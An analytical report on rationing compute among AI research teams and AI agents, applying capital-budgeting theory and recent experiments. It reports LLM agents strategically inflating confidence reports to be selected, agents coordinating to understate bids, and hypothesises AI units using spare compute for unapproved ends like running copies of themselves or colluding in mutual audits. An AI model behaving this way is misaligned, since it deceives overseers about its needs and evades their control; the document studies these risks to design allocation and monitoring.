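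Measuring how much compute people use would not have solved the problem. Ai2 retells a story from 2011 about a search company that reserved machines for jobs that kept them busy. Users responded by adding infinite loops to their programs.

### Shortages at OpenAI and Google

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team received much less than this. Its compute came through a regular budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter, which makes a four-year promise hard to rely on.

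OpenAI also has to divide compute between research and products. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. In April 2026, he said in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that its "most intense internal conversations" were about allocation. He predicted in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that the world will not have enough compute to satisfy demand.

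Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. This resembles Mon's model, in which a manager with a good outside offer may leave unless headquarters provides more capital, though the sequence does not prove that Shazeer left because of the cut.

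Google's AI research also competes for compute with its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. 博阳 (2026), in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸*, cites an August analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which said that the teams behind Google's Gemini models had repeatedly clashed with the cloud business over quotas and lost. But EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* reports that in October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said advanced research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has first claim on compute, even though this can limit cloud sales in the near term. SemiAnalysis was judging from outside, and Pichai has an interest in presenting research as the priority, so it is unclear how the quotas really changed.

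The shortage also affects customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded Google's capacity, and that Meta told its staff to use less.

This rationing is mostly forced by scarcity and takes place among human teams. Pichai said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so it cannot quickly buy more when it runs short. Ai2 designed its new system to keep every GPU busy, so it is not withholding GPUs to screen requests either. Scarcity gave Ai2's researchers a stronger reason to exaggerate rather than making them more honest. Inderst and Klein similarly found that a tighter pool of capital can make requests less reliable.

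In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean suggest that AI companies voluntarily ration compute by capping how much they use to make models more capable. The cap is meant to slow AI progress rather than to screen requests. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

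### Agents that exaggerate to be chosen

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, also draw on shared compute. An agent might request too much because it expects to gain from asking for more than it believes it needs, which is strategic overstatement, or because its honest estimate is wrong. As with division managers, penalties deter only strategic overstatement.

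*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of strategic overstatement. Six agents each retrieved material for a web search query and rated, from 0 to 1, their confidence that it was relevant. The system forwarded the work of the two agents that reported the highest confidence. Two agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the other four on smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

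The researchers fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When agents gained from being chosen, they reported confidence that was on average 0.218 higher than when they were just asked again. Among agents whose honest confidence would have left them out of the top two, 95.8 percent reported high enough confidence to get in.

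| Payoff | Average rise in reported confidence | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| None, asked again | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from being chosen | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from being chosen, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score reduced the exaggeration but could not stop it, because small lies barely lower the score. The score falls by the square of the error, so an agent with an honest confidence of 0.6 that needs 0.7 to be chosen expects to lose only 0.01 by exaggerating. The lie is worthwhile if the benefit of being chosen is larger than that.

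Zhou and colleagues then subtracted exactly the value of being chosen from each chosen agent's payoff, and let the agents look up the expected payoff of every possible report. Only 2.1 percent of agents below the cutoff moved above it. When the accuracy score was used alone, 75.3 percent did so with the lookup tool and 51.6 percent without it. The agents with the tool could also see their rivals' reports, which may explain part of the increase. Still, better information about payoffs seems to have made agents more honest under a sound rule and less honest under a flawed one.

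Another version also charged each chosen agent for the loss its selection caused the other agents, and rewarded it when an audit showed that its material was relevant. This reduced the share to 0.8 percent. The charge resembles the one in Dutta and Reichelstein's scheme for competing divisions. Both versions require the allocator to know how much being chosen is worth to an agent. In simulations where the allocator had that value wrong by 5 percent, the simpler version made the same selection as it would have with honest reports only about 15 percent of the time, and the other version did so 46.5 percent of the time.

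These agents exaggerated how good their work was, as an empire builder does, but made no claim about how much compute they needed. The researchers had told them they would be rewarded if chosen. The experiment therefore shows that agents will exaggerate in a report when offered a reward, but it does not show that they want more compute when nobody has given them a reason to.

### Agents that misjudge their own needs

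An agent can also waste compute even when it has nobody to deceive. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at once, with one shared budget. The problems came from mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning. Some models worked without tools and had a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Others could run programs and had a budget of actions. Each budget was either 20 or 80 percent of what the same model used without a limit.

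The researchers had also run each model on every problem separately, at a range of budgets, so they could work out which division of the shared budget would have solved the most problems. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting, the best division solved more problems than the model's own in 71 and the same number in one. The table shows how many of six programming problems were solved by two of the six models.

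| Setting and budget | GPT-5.5 | Best division | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, 20% | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1.88 |
| No tools, 80% | 2.60 | 3.12 | 2.68 | 3.48 |
| Tools, 20% | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 3.56 |
| Tools, 80% | 4.80 | 5.53 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

The best division is a demanding standard because it relies on knowledge of each problem that the model lacked at the start. It probably also benefits from luck, since the researchers ran each problem only five times at each budget and then picked the budgets that had worked well. But the models could easily have avoided some errors. Without tools and with the tighter budget, they spent 21 to 53 percent of their output on whichever problem came first, although the order was random and an equal share would have been 17 percent. With the looser budget, an equal split would have beaten at least three of the six models.

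The errors went in both directions. When budgets were tight and tools were available, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used too much of the budget on others. With looser budgets, they more often made some progress and then gave up on problems they had solved when given only one. An allocator who relied on such a model's estimates of what problems needed would therefore give too much in some cases and too little in others.

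General ability did not predict how well a model budgeted. Wang and colleagues found that models with nearly the same score on a broad capability index differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in the share of achievable answers they missed. A rule requiring three of the models to try every problem once before working further on any of them helped in some subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.6 to 4.1 under the rule, but Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.2 to 0.5. The researchers suggest that a model learns more from a first attempt at a programming problem about whether further work will help, because it can test its program.

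An agent may overspend even when it is told its limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites evidence that models often exceed a tight budget when only the prompt mentions it. It also describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. Ye and Tan instead set a budget before the task starts and stop the agent when the budget runs out, which cut token use by 90 percent in tasks with repeated rounds of work. They add that an agent usually exists for only one task, so punishing it afterwards achieves nothing. The penalties for lying in Harris and Raviv's or Malenko's models would therefore have to take effect while the agent was still running, or fall on whoever deployed it.

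Average use is a poor test of whether an agent asked for too much compute, so some requests that look padded may be accurate. *AgentLens* (2026) describes how an agent uses the machine it runs on in bursts. The agent hardly uses the processor while it waits for a remote language model to reply, but its demand jumps for a few seconds when it starts a tool. Reserving enough for the peak leaves the processor idle most of the time, while reserving only the average risks making the tools fail.

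When an agent does one job repeatedly, an allocator may be able to rely on its past use instead of a request. *Justitia* (2025) recorded 100 runs of a fact-checking agent and found that the input to its query-writing step was always between 360 and 380 tokens long. An agent with such steady needs has little room to exaggerate them to an allocator who keeps records. Agents doing open-ended research are probably harder to predict, for the same reason that Ai2's researchers are.

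### When agents compete for a shared resource

Several agents can overload a system even if none of them lies. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource. The agents could not communicate. If requests stayed within capacity, the agents that had requested a unit gained a point and the others lost one. If requests exceeded capacity, the reverse happened.

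With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents deciding by coin toss would have exceeded it in 31.25 percent. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models reason alike from the same history and so tend to ask at the same time. Every agent wanted exactly one unit and lost a point if it asked in an overloaded round. Since none could overstate its need, the overloads reflected poor coordination rather than padding.

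The exact rates deserve little weight because the models were already old by late 2026 and the runs differed in several ways besides model size. The researchers also gave many agents personalities, which had a large effect. In groups of three sharing one unit, agents that the prompt described as cautious exceeded capacity in 25 percent of rounds, and optimistic ones in 89 percent. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. If four agents overload the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson classify 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent runs with larger models as a type that averaged only 21 percent.

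A price gives agents a reason to ask for less, but they can work together to keep the price low. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. When the prompt told agents to maximize their gain in the current round only, they settled on the bids that economic theory predicts for selfish players.

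Suppose two agents compete for a resource and each values the whole of it at 2, as one agent in the study did. If both were selfish, each would bid 0.5 and get half the resource, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each would still get half, but the net gain would be 0.9. In another version, the prompt stated that lower bids would benefit everyone, and suggested signaling cooperation and punishing rivals who took advantage of it. The agents then cut their bids, in one round to 0.1 and 0.2. An allocator who judged the resource's value by total bids would have concluded that it had fallen by 70 percent.

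This understatement is also strategic. Leitner and Behrens expected departments to start cooperating against headquarters once they could communicate, and these agents did so while seeing only each other's bids. But the prompt gave them the plan, so the experiment does not show that they would have thought of it themselves. Yao and colleagues found that cooperation failed in larger groups where agents saw only the total of all bids.

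An allocator can also set the price an agent faces for compute. Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, tested a controller at Tencent that announces a quality target and a subsidy for token costs. A second program, the executor, then chooses how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed the prompt should be and how freely to use tools. With a 30 percent subsidy, the executor counts each token at 70 percent of its real price, so lowering the subsidy works like raising a capital charge.

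The best version used 581 tokens per turn, 17.4 percent fewer than a cautious fixed policy. A language model rated the quality of its answers at 0.894, compared with 0.899 for the fixed policy. The test covered 60 turns for each of five policies, which is too few to rule out a small loss of quality.

The incentive did not achieve this alone. About 80 percent of the executor's choices crossed at least one safety threshold before Wang added hard limits. With the limits in place, a replay of past sessions showed that 64 percent of coding tasks that needed tools would have received too small a tool budget. A special allowance for coding reduced that to 1 percent but cut the estimated savings from 47 to 35 percent. The study does not test misreporting, because the executor had learned from examples of sensible resource use and did not benefit from getting more resources.

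### The missing test of padded compute requests

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether AI agents pad their requests for compute. An agent that is trained to complete tasks and does not pay for compute could have a motive to pad them, because a larger budget makes failure less likely.

To test this, researchers would need tasks whose real compute needs they know. Wang and colleagues' separate runs come close, because they show how often a model solves each problem at each budget. Researchers could ask the model to request a budget in advance, first when it would lose any unused compute and then when it could save that compute for later tasks. The gap between the first request and the known need would measure honest error, and any increase in the second request would measure padding.

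## What deliberate compute rationing would cost

An AI unit that knows how much compute its task needs, and gains from having more, poses the same problem as a division that pads its costs. Nobody appears to have applied Antle and Eppen's model to such a unit, so any figure for what rationing would cost is an inference from the theory.

In a compute version of the earlier example, a unit requests GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour) for a task. The task's results are worth as much as the company could get from using 110,000 GPU-hours elsewhere. The unit knows how many GPU-hours the task needs, but headquarters knows only that the number is between 80,000 and 120,000, with every amount equally likely.

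The best limit is again 95,000 GPU-hours, which excludes half of the worthwhile tasks but only a quarter of their value. Refusals and slack each cause an average loss equivalent to 2,810 GPU-hours per proposed task.

### Spare compute that does harm

A lavish office usually costs the company only its price. Spare compute could do harm beyond its price if an AI unit used it for something nobody approved, such as running extra copies of itself. Let w be the average harm from a spare GPU-hour beyond its price, measured in GPU-hours. If one spare hour in a thousand goes to such a use and does damage worth a thousand GPU-hours, w is 1.

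Each hour of slack now costs headquarters 1 + w, so the condition for the best limit becomes

R − b = (1 + w)F(b)/f(b).

In the example, this is 110 − b = (1 + w)(b − 80). A negative w means the unit uses spare compute for something headquarters values.

| w | Best limit | Slack | Lost on refused tasks | Headquarters keeps | Keeps if it funds everything up to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 110 | 11.25 | 0 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
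| −0.75 | 104 | 7.20 | 0.45 | 9.00 | 8.44 |
| −0.5 | 100 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 7.50 | 5.63 |
| 0 | 95 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.63 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 3.75 | −11.25 |
| 3 | 86 | 0.45 | 7.20 | 2.25 | −33.75 |

When w is 1, headquarters refuses two-thirds of the worthwhile tasks and gives up 44 percent of their value. Funding every request up to 110 would then be worse than funding none. When w is −1, spare compute is as useful to headquarters as any other compute, and it refuses no worthwhile tasks. The best limit stays above 80 however large the harm, because a unit that needs 80 has almost nothing to spare under a limit just above 80.

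A limit also caps what any one unit can have left over, which matters for safety and doesn't show in the average. The cap is 15 at a limit of 95 and 10 at a limit of 90. If a harmful use needs at least 12 in one place, a limit of 92 rules it out, unless several units pool what they have.

Headquarters could also monitor what the units run. Monitoring that removed all the harm would lower w from 1 to 0 and raise what headquarters keeps from 3.75 to 5.63. Monitoring is therefore worth up to 1.88 per task proposed, a little under 2 percent of a task's value. Unlike a tighter limit, it also lets headquarters fund more of the good tasks.

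### What a larger budget does for the unit

The manager in the theory keeps whatever the project does not use. An AI agent probably gains by using more compute, because that makes it more likely to succeed. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, Claude Opus 5.0 did better research when it spent more on reasoning. The most expensive setup cost 53 percent more in total than the same model at its ordinary maximum and was 1.38 times as compute-efficient (95 percent confidence interval 0.86 to 2.18). Because the interval includes 1, going beyond the ordinary maximum may have gained nothing.

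A task like this has no sharp minimum compute requirement. Suppose success is worth as much as 150 of compute, and the chance of success is 60 percent with 80 of compute, 80 percent with 100 and 90 percent with 120. Going from 80 to 100 adds 30 of expected value for 20 of compute, while going from 100 to 120 adds only 15 for another 20, so headquarters would stop at 100. A unit that cares only about success, and not about how much compute it uses, would ask for 120.

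This unit resembles an empire builder more than a manager who pads costs, so the remedy is a limit on scale or a charge for compute. Its overspending also loses less money than padding does, because the last 20 brings back three-quarters of its price, which corresponds to a w of −0.75 in the table. At that value the best limit is 104, and refusals forfeit only 4 percent of the possible gain. If most waste by AI units is of this kind, a limit designed for pure slack is much too tight.

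A tight compute limit also makes it hard to see what a unit loses under it. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that raising the compute caps on AI agents changes how capable they appear and how difficult a task they can solve. If headquarters judges a unit by what it achieved under a low cap, it will underestimate what the unit could have done with more, and the low cap will seem justified.

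### A unit that cannot predict its own need

In the theory, a division knows when its project costs more than the limit and doesn't start it, so the limit screens out expensive projects before anyone spends anything on them. An AI unit that cannot predict how much compute it will need will start anyway and may run out.

In the example, such a unit finishes within the limit of 95 only 37.5 percent of the time, and otherwise uses all 95 and delivers nothing. Headquarters loses an average of 51 per task, even if it recovers whatever the successful units leave over. If it instead let every unit finish and recovered the rest, it would gain an average of 10, since the task is worth 110 and needs 100 on average. The limit would have been best for a well-informed unit, but here it is much worse than letting every unit finish. The loss is smaller if an unfinished task still has some value or if the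 unit can save its work and continue later.

The models Wang and colleagues tested look more like the poorly informed unit. They misjudged how to divide a budget among problems they had already solved one at a time. The researchers also measured how often models changed strategy in a way that made sense given new evidence and the remaining budget, and only one of six, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored above 50 percent.

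If the unit knows no more than headquarters, it has no private information to exploit, so headquarters has no reason to refuse good tasks. Headquarters should then work from its own estimate of the average need. A limit is still useful against runaway spending, but it should be far above that average.

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, set a limit of this kind. Their AI agents turned 1,000 research papers into test environments for AI researchers, and software outside the agents enforced a budget of up to 70 GPU-hours per paper. When the budget ran out, the agent had to finish with what it had. The median paper used 0.4 GPU-hours and all 1,000 together used 2,286, so at most 32 papers could have reached the limit. The agents did not expand their work to fill the allowance. However, the researchers had favored papers that needed little compute, and the agents had no evident reason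 to use more.

### What logs can establish

Computers record their own use far more completely than factories do. Logs can show which program ran on which GPU, for how long and at whose request. This makes it easy to check what a unit did with its compute, and so to reduce w. But the fact that a unit used compute does not prove that it needed it, as the infinite loops in Ai2's anecdote show.

Someone has to attempt a task with less compute to learn how much it needed. An audit that always revealed the true need would let headquarters keep the full 11.25 in the example, so it is worth up to 5.6 per task when spare compute does no harm (w = 0) and up to 7.5 when w is 1. A trial run at a twentieth of full scale would cost about 5, so running one for every task would be barely worthwhile when w is 0. Running trials only for the larger requests, as in Harris and Raviv's model, would be more worthwhile.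 A small trial may also mislead, since some problems appear only at full scale.

AI agents can do some of the checking. In Lu and colleagues' system, each agent reported its progress at the end of its turn, and the next agent audited the report and sent back whatever the work did not support. Later checks sent back at least one stage of the work in 37 percent of the environments. The reports covered progress, not compute, and an agent may have overstated its progress in good faith. Still, the figure is high enough that an agent's unaudited report is a weak basis for a budget.

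### Taking back what a unit does not use

Headquarters can move an idle GPU from one unit to another, but it cannot recover leftover money that a manager has spent on an office. Under Ai2's old rules, each team had a limited number of GPUs that nobody could take away. It could run more jobs on idle GPUs if it accepted that the software might interrupt those jobs. Because jobs on a team's own GPUs were protected, on-call engineers spent most of their support-ticket time negotiating when to shut down jobs on machines that needed maintenance.

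Suppose spare compute does no harm beyond the hours wasted. If headquarters recovers half of all slack, it loses only half of each spare hour it grants, and the best limit rises from 95 to 100. If it recovers 90 percent, the best limit is about 107, and refusals forfeit less than 1 percent of the possible gain. Reclaiming compute therefore removes most of the reason for rationing it, provided that units leave their spare GPUs idle. But a unit that gains from holding compute has a reason to keep jobs running on it, and headquarters would have to tell the useful jobs from the others.

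Letting units save unused hours for later tasks gives them a reason to release GPUs. If a unit exists for only one task, headquarters could credit the hours to whoever deployed it, provided that person sets the unit's budget.

Compute also suits staged funding better than most equipment does. The model of Baiman and colleagues assumes that a company that stops early gets nothing back, which fits research equipment too specialized to resell for much. If headquarters stops an AI unit halfway, it recovers every GPU-hour the unit has not yet run, and the unit loses any benefit it was getting from spare compute. Headquarters can therefore release 80 GPU-hours at first and the rest only as the unit makes progress. It still risks losing the compute already used, which is a reason to check progress early.

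### Copies of one model

Division managers differ in honesty and optimism, so some of their errors cancel, but copies of one model may all err in the same direction. Suppose 100 units each need a compute budget of about 100 and typically misstate their need by 10. If the errors are independent, the total request is typically off by 100, or 1 percent of the pool. If every unit makes the same error, the total is off by 1,000, or 10 percent, and every unit could run short at once.

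A shared error is also easier to correct. If trials on 20 tasks show that a model asks for 15 percent more than it needs, headquarters can apply the correction to thousands of requests from the same model. It can run those trials before giving the model a budget, which no company can do with a new manager. The correction works only for unintentional overestimates, not for a model that pads its requests on purpose and expects the deduction. A new version of the model may also need a new correction.

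Copies of a model audit each other poorly because they may share the same blind spots or recognize a common interest. Lu and colleagues therefore rotated among four model families, and the agent that gave final approval had not taken part in the construction.

### Keeping to the limit when rivals are ahead

Software can enforce a limit that no agent can argue with, but people set the number and can change it. Once a unit has turned down 95, headquarters has the same temptation to improve its offer as with any division. Competition adds to that temptation, because a task that would bring a new model out before a rival's might be worth 140 instead of 110, and the best limit would then rise to 110. Headquarters would be right to raise it, but an outsider could not distinguish that decision from giving in. Units that see limits rise for urgent tasks also have a reason to call every task urgent.

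OpenAI reportedly failed to give its Superalignment team the compute it had promised, which suggests that it is hard to hold an AI company to its commitments on compute. A limit is easiest to keep when other jobs are already using the remaining compute, since headquarters would have to interrupt them to raise the limit, and hardest when GPUs are visibly idle.

### Where refused compute goes

The average loss of 2.81 on refused tasks applies only if the compute they would have used earns its usual return elsewhere. In that case, the company loses only 10 when headquarters refuses a task that is worth 110 and needs 100 of compute. If the GPUs sit idle instead, the company loses the whole 110. At a limit of 95, headquarters refuses five tasks in eight, so idle GPUs would raise the average loss per proposed task from 2.81 to 69. If the compute goes to uses worth half its price, the average loss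 is 35.

Requests for compute at Ai2 far exceed the supply, so another job is nearly always waiting. A limit on each unit's use would mostly move compute between projects, and any loss would depend on whether the next job was a good one. A company that deliberately used less compute than it owned would lose much more.

A company may still want to ration compute to slow AI progress, as with the cap that Larsen and Dean propose. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that, within two families of models, each doubling of training compute lengthens the tasks a model can do by roughly the same percentage. Some lost output is the purpose of such a cap, but it brings no benefit to a company that only wants honest requests.

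### How much research output depends on compute

The loss from rationing compute depends on how much research output changes with compute. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage by which output changes when an input changes by 1 percent. Published estimates differ widely, and none measures what happens when a company cuts the compute of its AI agents.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put the elasticity at about 0.2. They took it from the share of income in American research and development organizations that does not go to employees, and found that it fits decades of growth in AI papers, patents and benchmark scores reasonably well. It is probably too low for AI companies, which spend a much larger share of their money on compute than research organizations in general do.

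Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to AI companies. If a company spends its research budget as well as it can, the elasticity of each input equals its share of the budget. Otherwise the company could get more research from the same money by moving some to another input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are around a third of the cost of training models. If compute is the other two-thirds, its elasticity is about 0.67. But a company that misjudges the value of compute will also spend the wrong share on it, so the share will reflect only the company's belief about that value.

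The most direct evidence comes from outside AI companies. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, study 711 projects on XSEDE, a network of American supercomputers. A committee judged how much computing each project would need if supply were unlimited. A formula then cut the recommendations to fit what was available, so projects received different shares of their assessed need for reasons that had little to do with their quality. A 10 percent larger allocation led to 15 percent more papers, though the extra papers drew fewer citations. Output may have risen more than proportionally because a slightly smaller allocation can rule out some large simulations altogether.

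| Basis | Elasticity | Output lost with 10% less compute | Output lost with 50% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.2 | 2% | 13% |
| Cunningham and colleagues' rule, with compute at two-thirds of costs | 0.67 | 7% | 37% |
| Boudou and McKeon | 1.5 | 15% | 65% |

The middle row is the most reasonable for an AI company today, though the last column extrapolates all three estimates well beyond the changes they describe. The figure will probably rise, because AI units run on compute and a cut therefore reduces both the experiments and the researchers who run them. If AI did all the research, compute would be almost the only cost, and 10 percent less of it would mean nearly 10 percent less research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months,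 but they found no data on how large that share is at any company.

It is unclear whether a company could make up for a cut in compute with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how four AI companies adjusted their mix of staff and compute as wages and computing prices changed between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model implies that staff and compute easily replace each other, while the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models, implies that they hardly do.

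The difference matters most for deep cuts. If a company divides its research budget equally between staff and compute, a 20 percent cut in compute reduces research effort by about 10 percent in the first version and 20 percent in the second. A 90 percent cut reduces it by about 54 percent in the first and 90 percent in the second. The estimates rest on 27 observations and on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite another estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs used 10 percent. The two sources are far apart, though they may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

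*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) agrees with the second version, since the AI coders it models contribute less and less as compute for experiments runs short. By its own account, many of its parameters are intuitive guesses.

Comparisons of published papers make compute seem less important, but they leave out the projects that a lack of compute prevented, which are the main loss from rationing. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers on language processing. Among those that reported enough detail about their hardware, ten times the GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in citation ranking. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one between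 citations and total processing power.

None of these estimates measures how much padding a cut would prevent. Suppose units waste 20 percent of their compute, so 80 of every 100 GPU-hours are useful. A company that leaves 10 of those 100 hours idle to enforce its limits breaks even if waste falls to 11 percent of the remaining 90, because 80 useful hours are left. This break-even point is the same for any elasticity, but the elasticity determines how much the company loses if units keep padding as before. On the middle estimate, it loses about 7 percent of its research output.

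A company could measure how much progress it loses by refusing requests for compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, and note that using AI labor would make the experiment cheaper. A company that already limits its AI units' compute could vary the limits at random and compare the results at little extra expense. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. This would be cheaper still, but managers who want more compute have a reason to exaggerate.

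### Safety work

A limit based on a task's value is only as accurate as the estimate of that value. Research on preventing AI accidents is hard to value because it may never produce revenue or a faster model, and when it succeeds, no accident occurs. Suppose a safety task is worth 110, but headquarters credits it with 90 because it cannot measure the rest. The best limit for a value of 90 is 85, and at that limit headquarters refuses five-sixths of the worthwhile tasks. The value lost rises from 2.8 to 7.8. If headquarters credits the task with less than 80, it funds none of them.

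Boudou and McKeon found that researchers with more compute moved towards newer and less popular topics. Those with less presumably stayed closer to familiar ones. Where safety research depends on unusual ideas, rationing could therefore narrow it as well as shrink it.

Some safety tasks also become misleading when compute runs short. Companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, and AISI's results suggest that a modest compute cap makes a model look less capable than it is. A company that rationed those tests could approve a model that it would have rejected after a fuller test. The same applies to monitoring, where a cut that let w rise from 0 to 1 would lose the company 1.88 on every task its other units propose.

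Reserving a share of compute for safety removes the need to estimate a return for each safety task. The people who run the work then decide which tasks come first, as Ai2's teams do within their shares. But headquarters still has to choose the share, and a reserve that is easier to draw on than the general pool will attract projects that have little to do with safety. Safety units can also pad their requests, and inflated claims of importance are especially hard to disprove when the work has no measurable return. Independent review of the projects that use the reserve is therefore more useful here than a high hurdle rate.

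### When each rule is the better choice

Headquarters does best without rationing when it loses little to slack. If it recovers 90 percent of spare compute and the rest does no harm, the best limit beats funding everything up to 110 by only 0.1 per task, which would hardly justify running the system. Refusing requests also makes little sense when units cannot predict their needs or when GPUs would otherwise sit idle.

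A hurdle works well when someone outside the unit can measure a task's value, such as how much faster a program runs, but only the unit knows how much compute the task takes. Headquarters can then compare tasks of different sizes by their return per GPU-hour. A single GPU-hour limit for every task would exclude large tasks, however valuable.

A fixed limit is better when the unit writes its own forecast, when it wants more compute regardless of the return, or when a large block of spare compute could do serious damage. One limit for several tasks is usually better than a separate limit for each, as with a division's projects.

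An audit is better than rationing when it uses fewer resources than would otherwise be lost to slack and refusals. Audits therefore suit large requests, tasks that a small trial can represent, and units whose spare compute could do harm. For very small tasks, even a brief trial can use more compute than the padding, so a generous limit enforced by software is enough.
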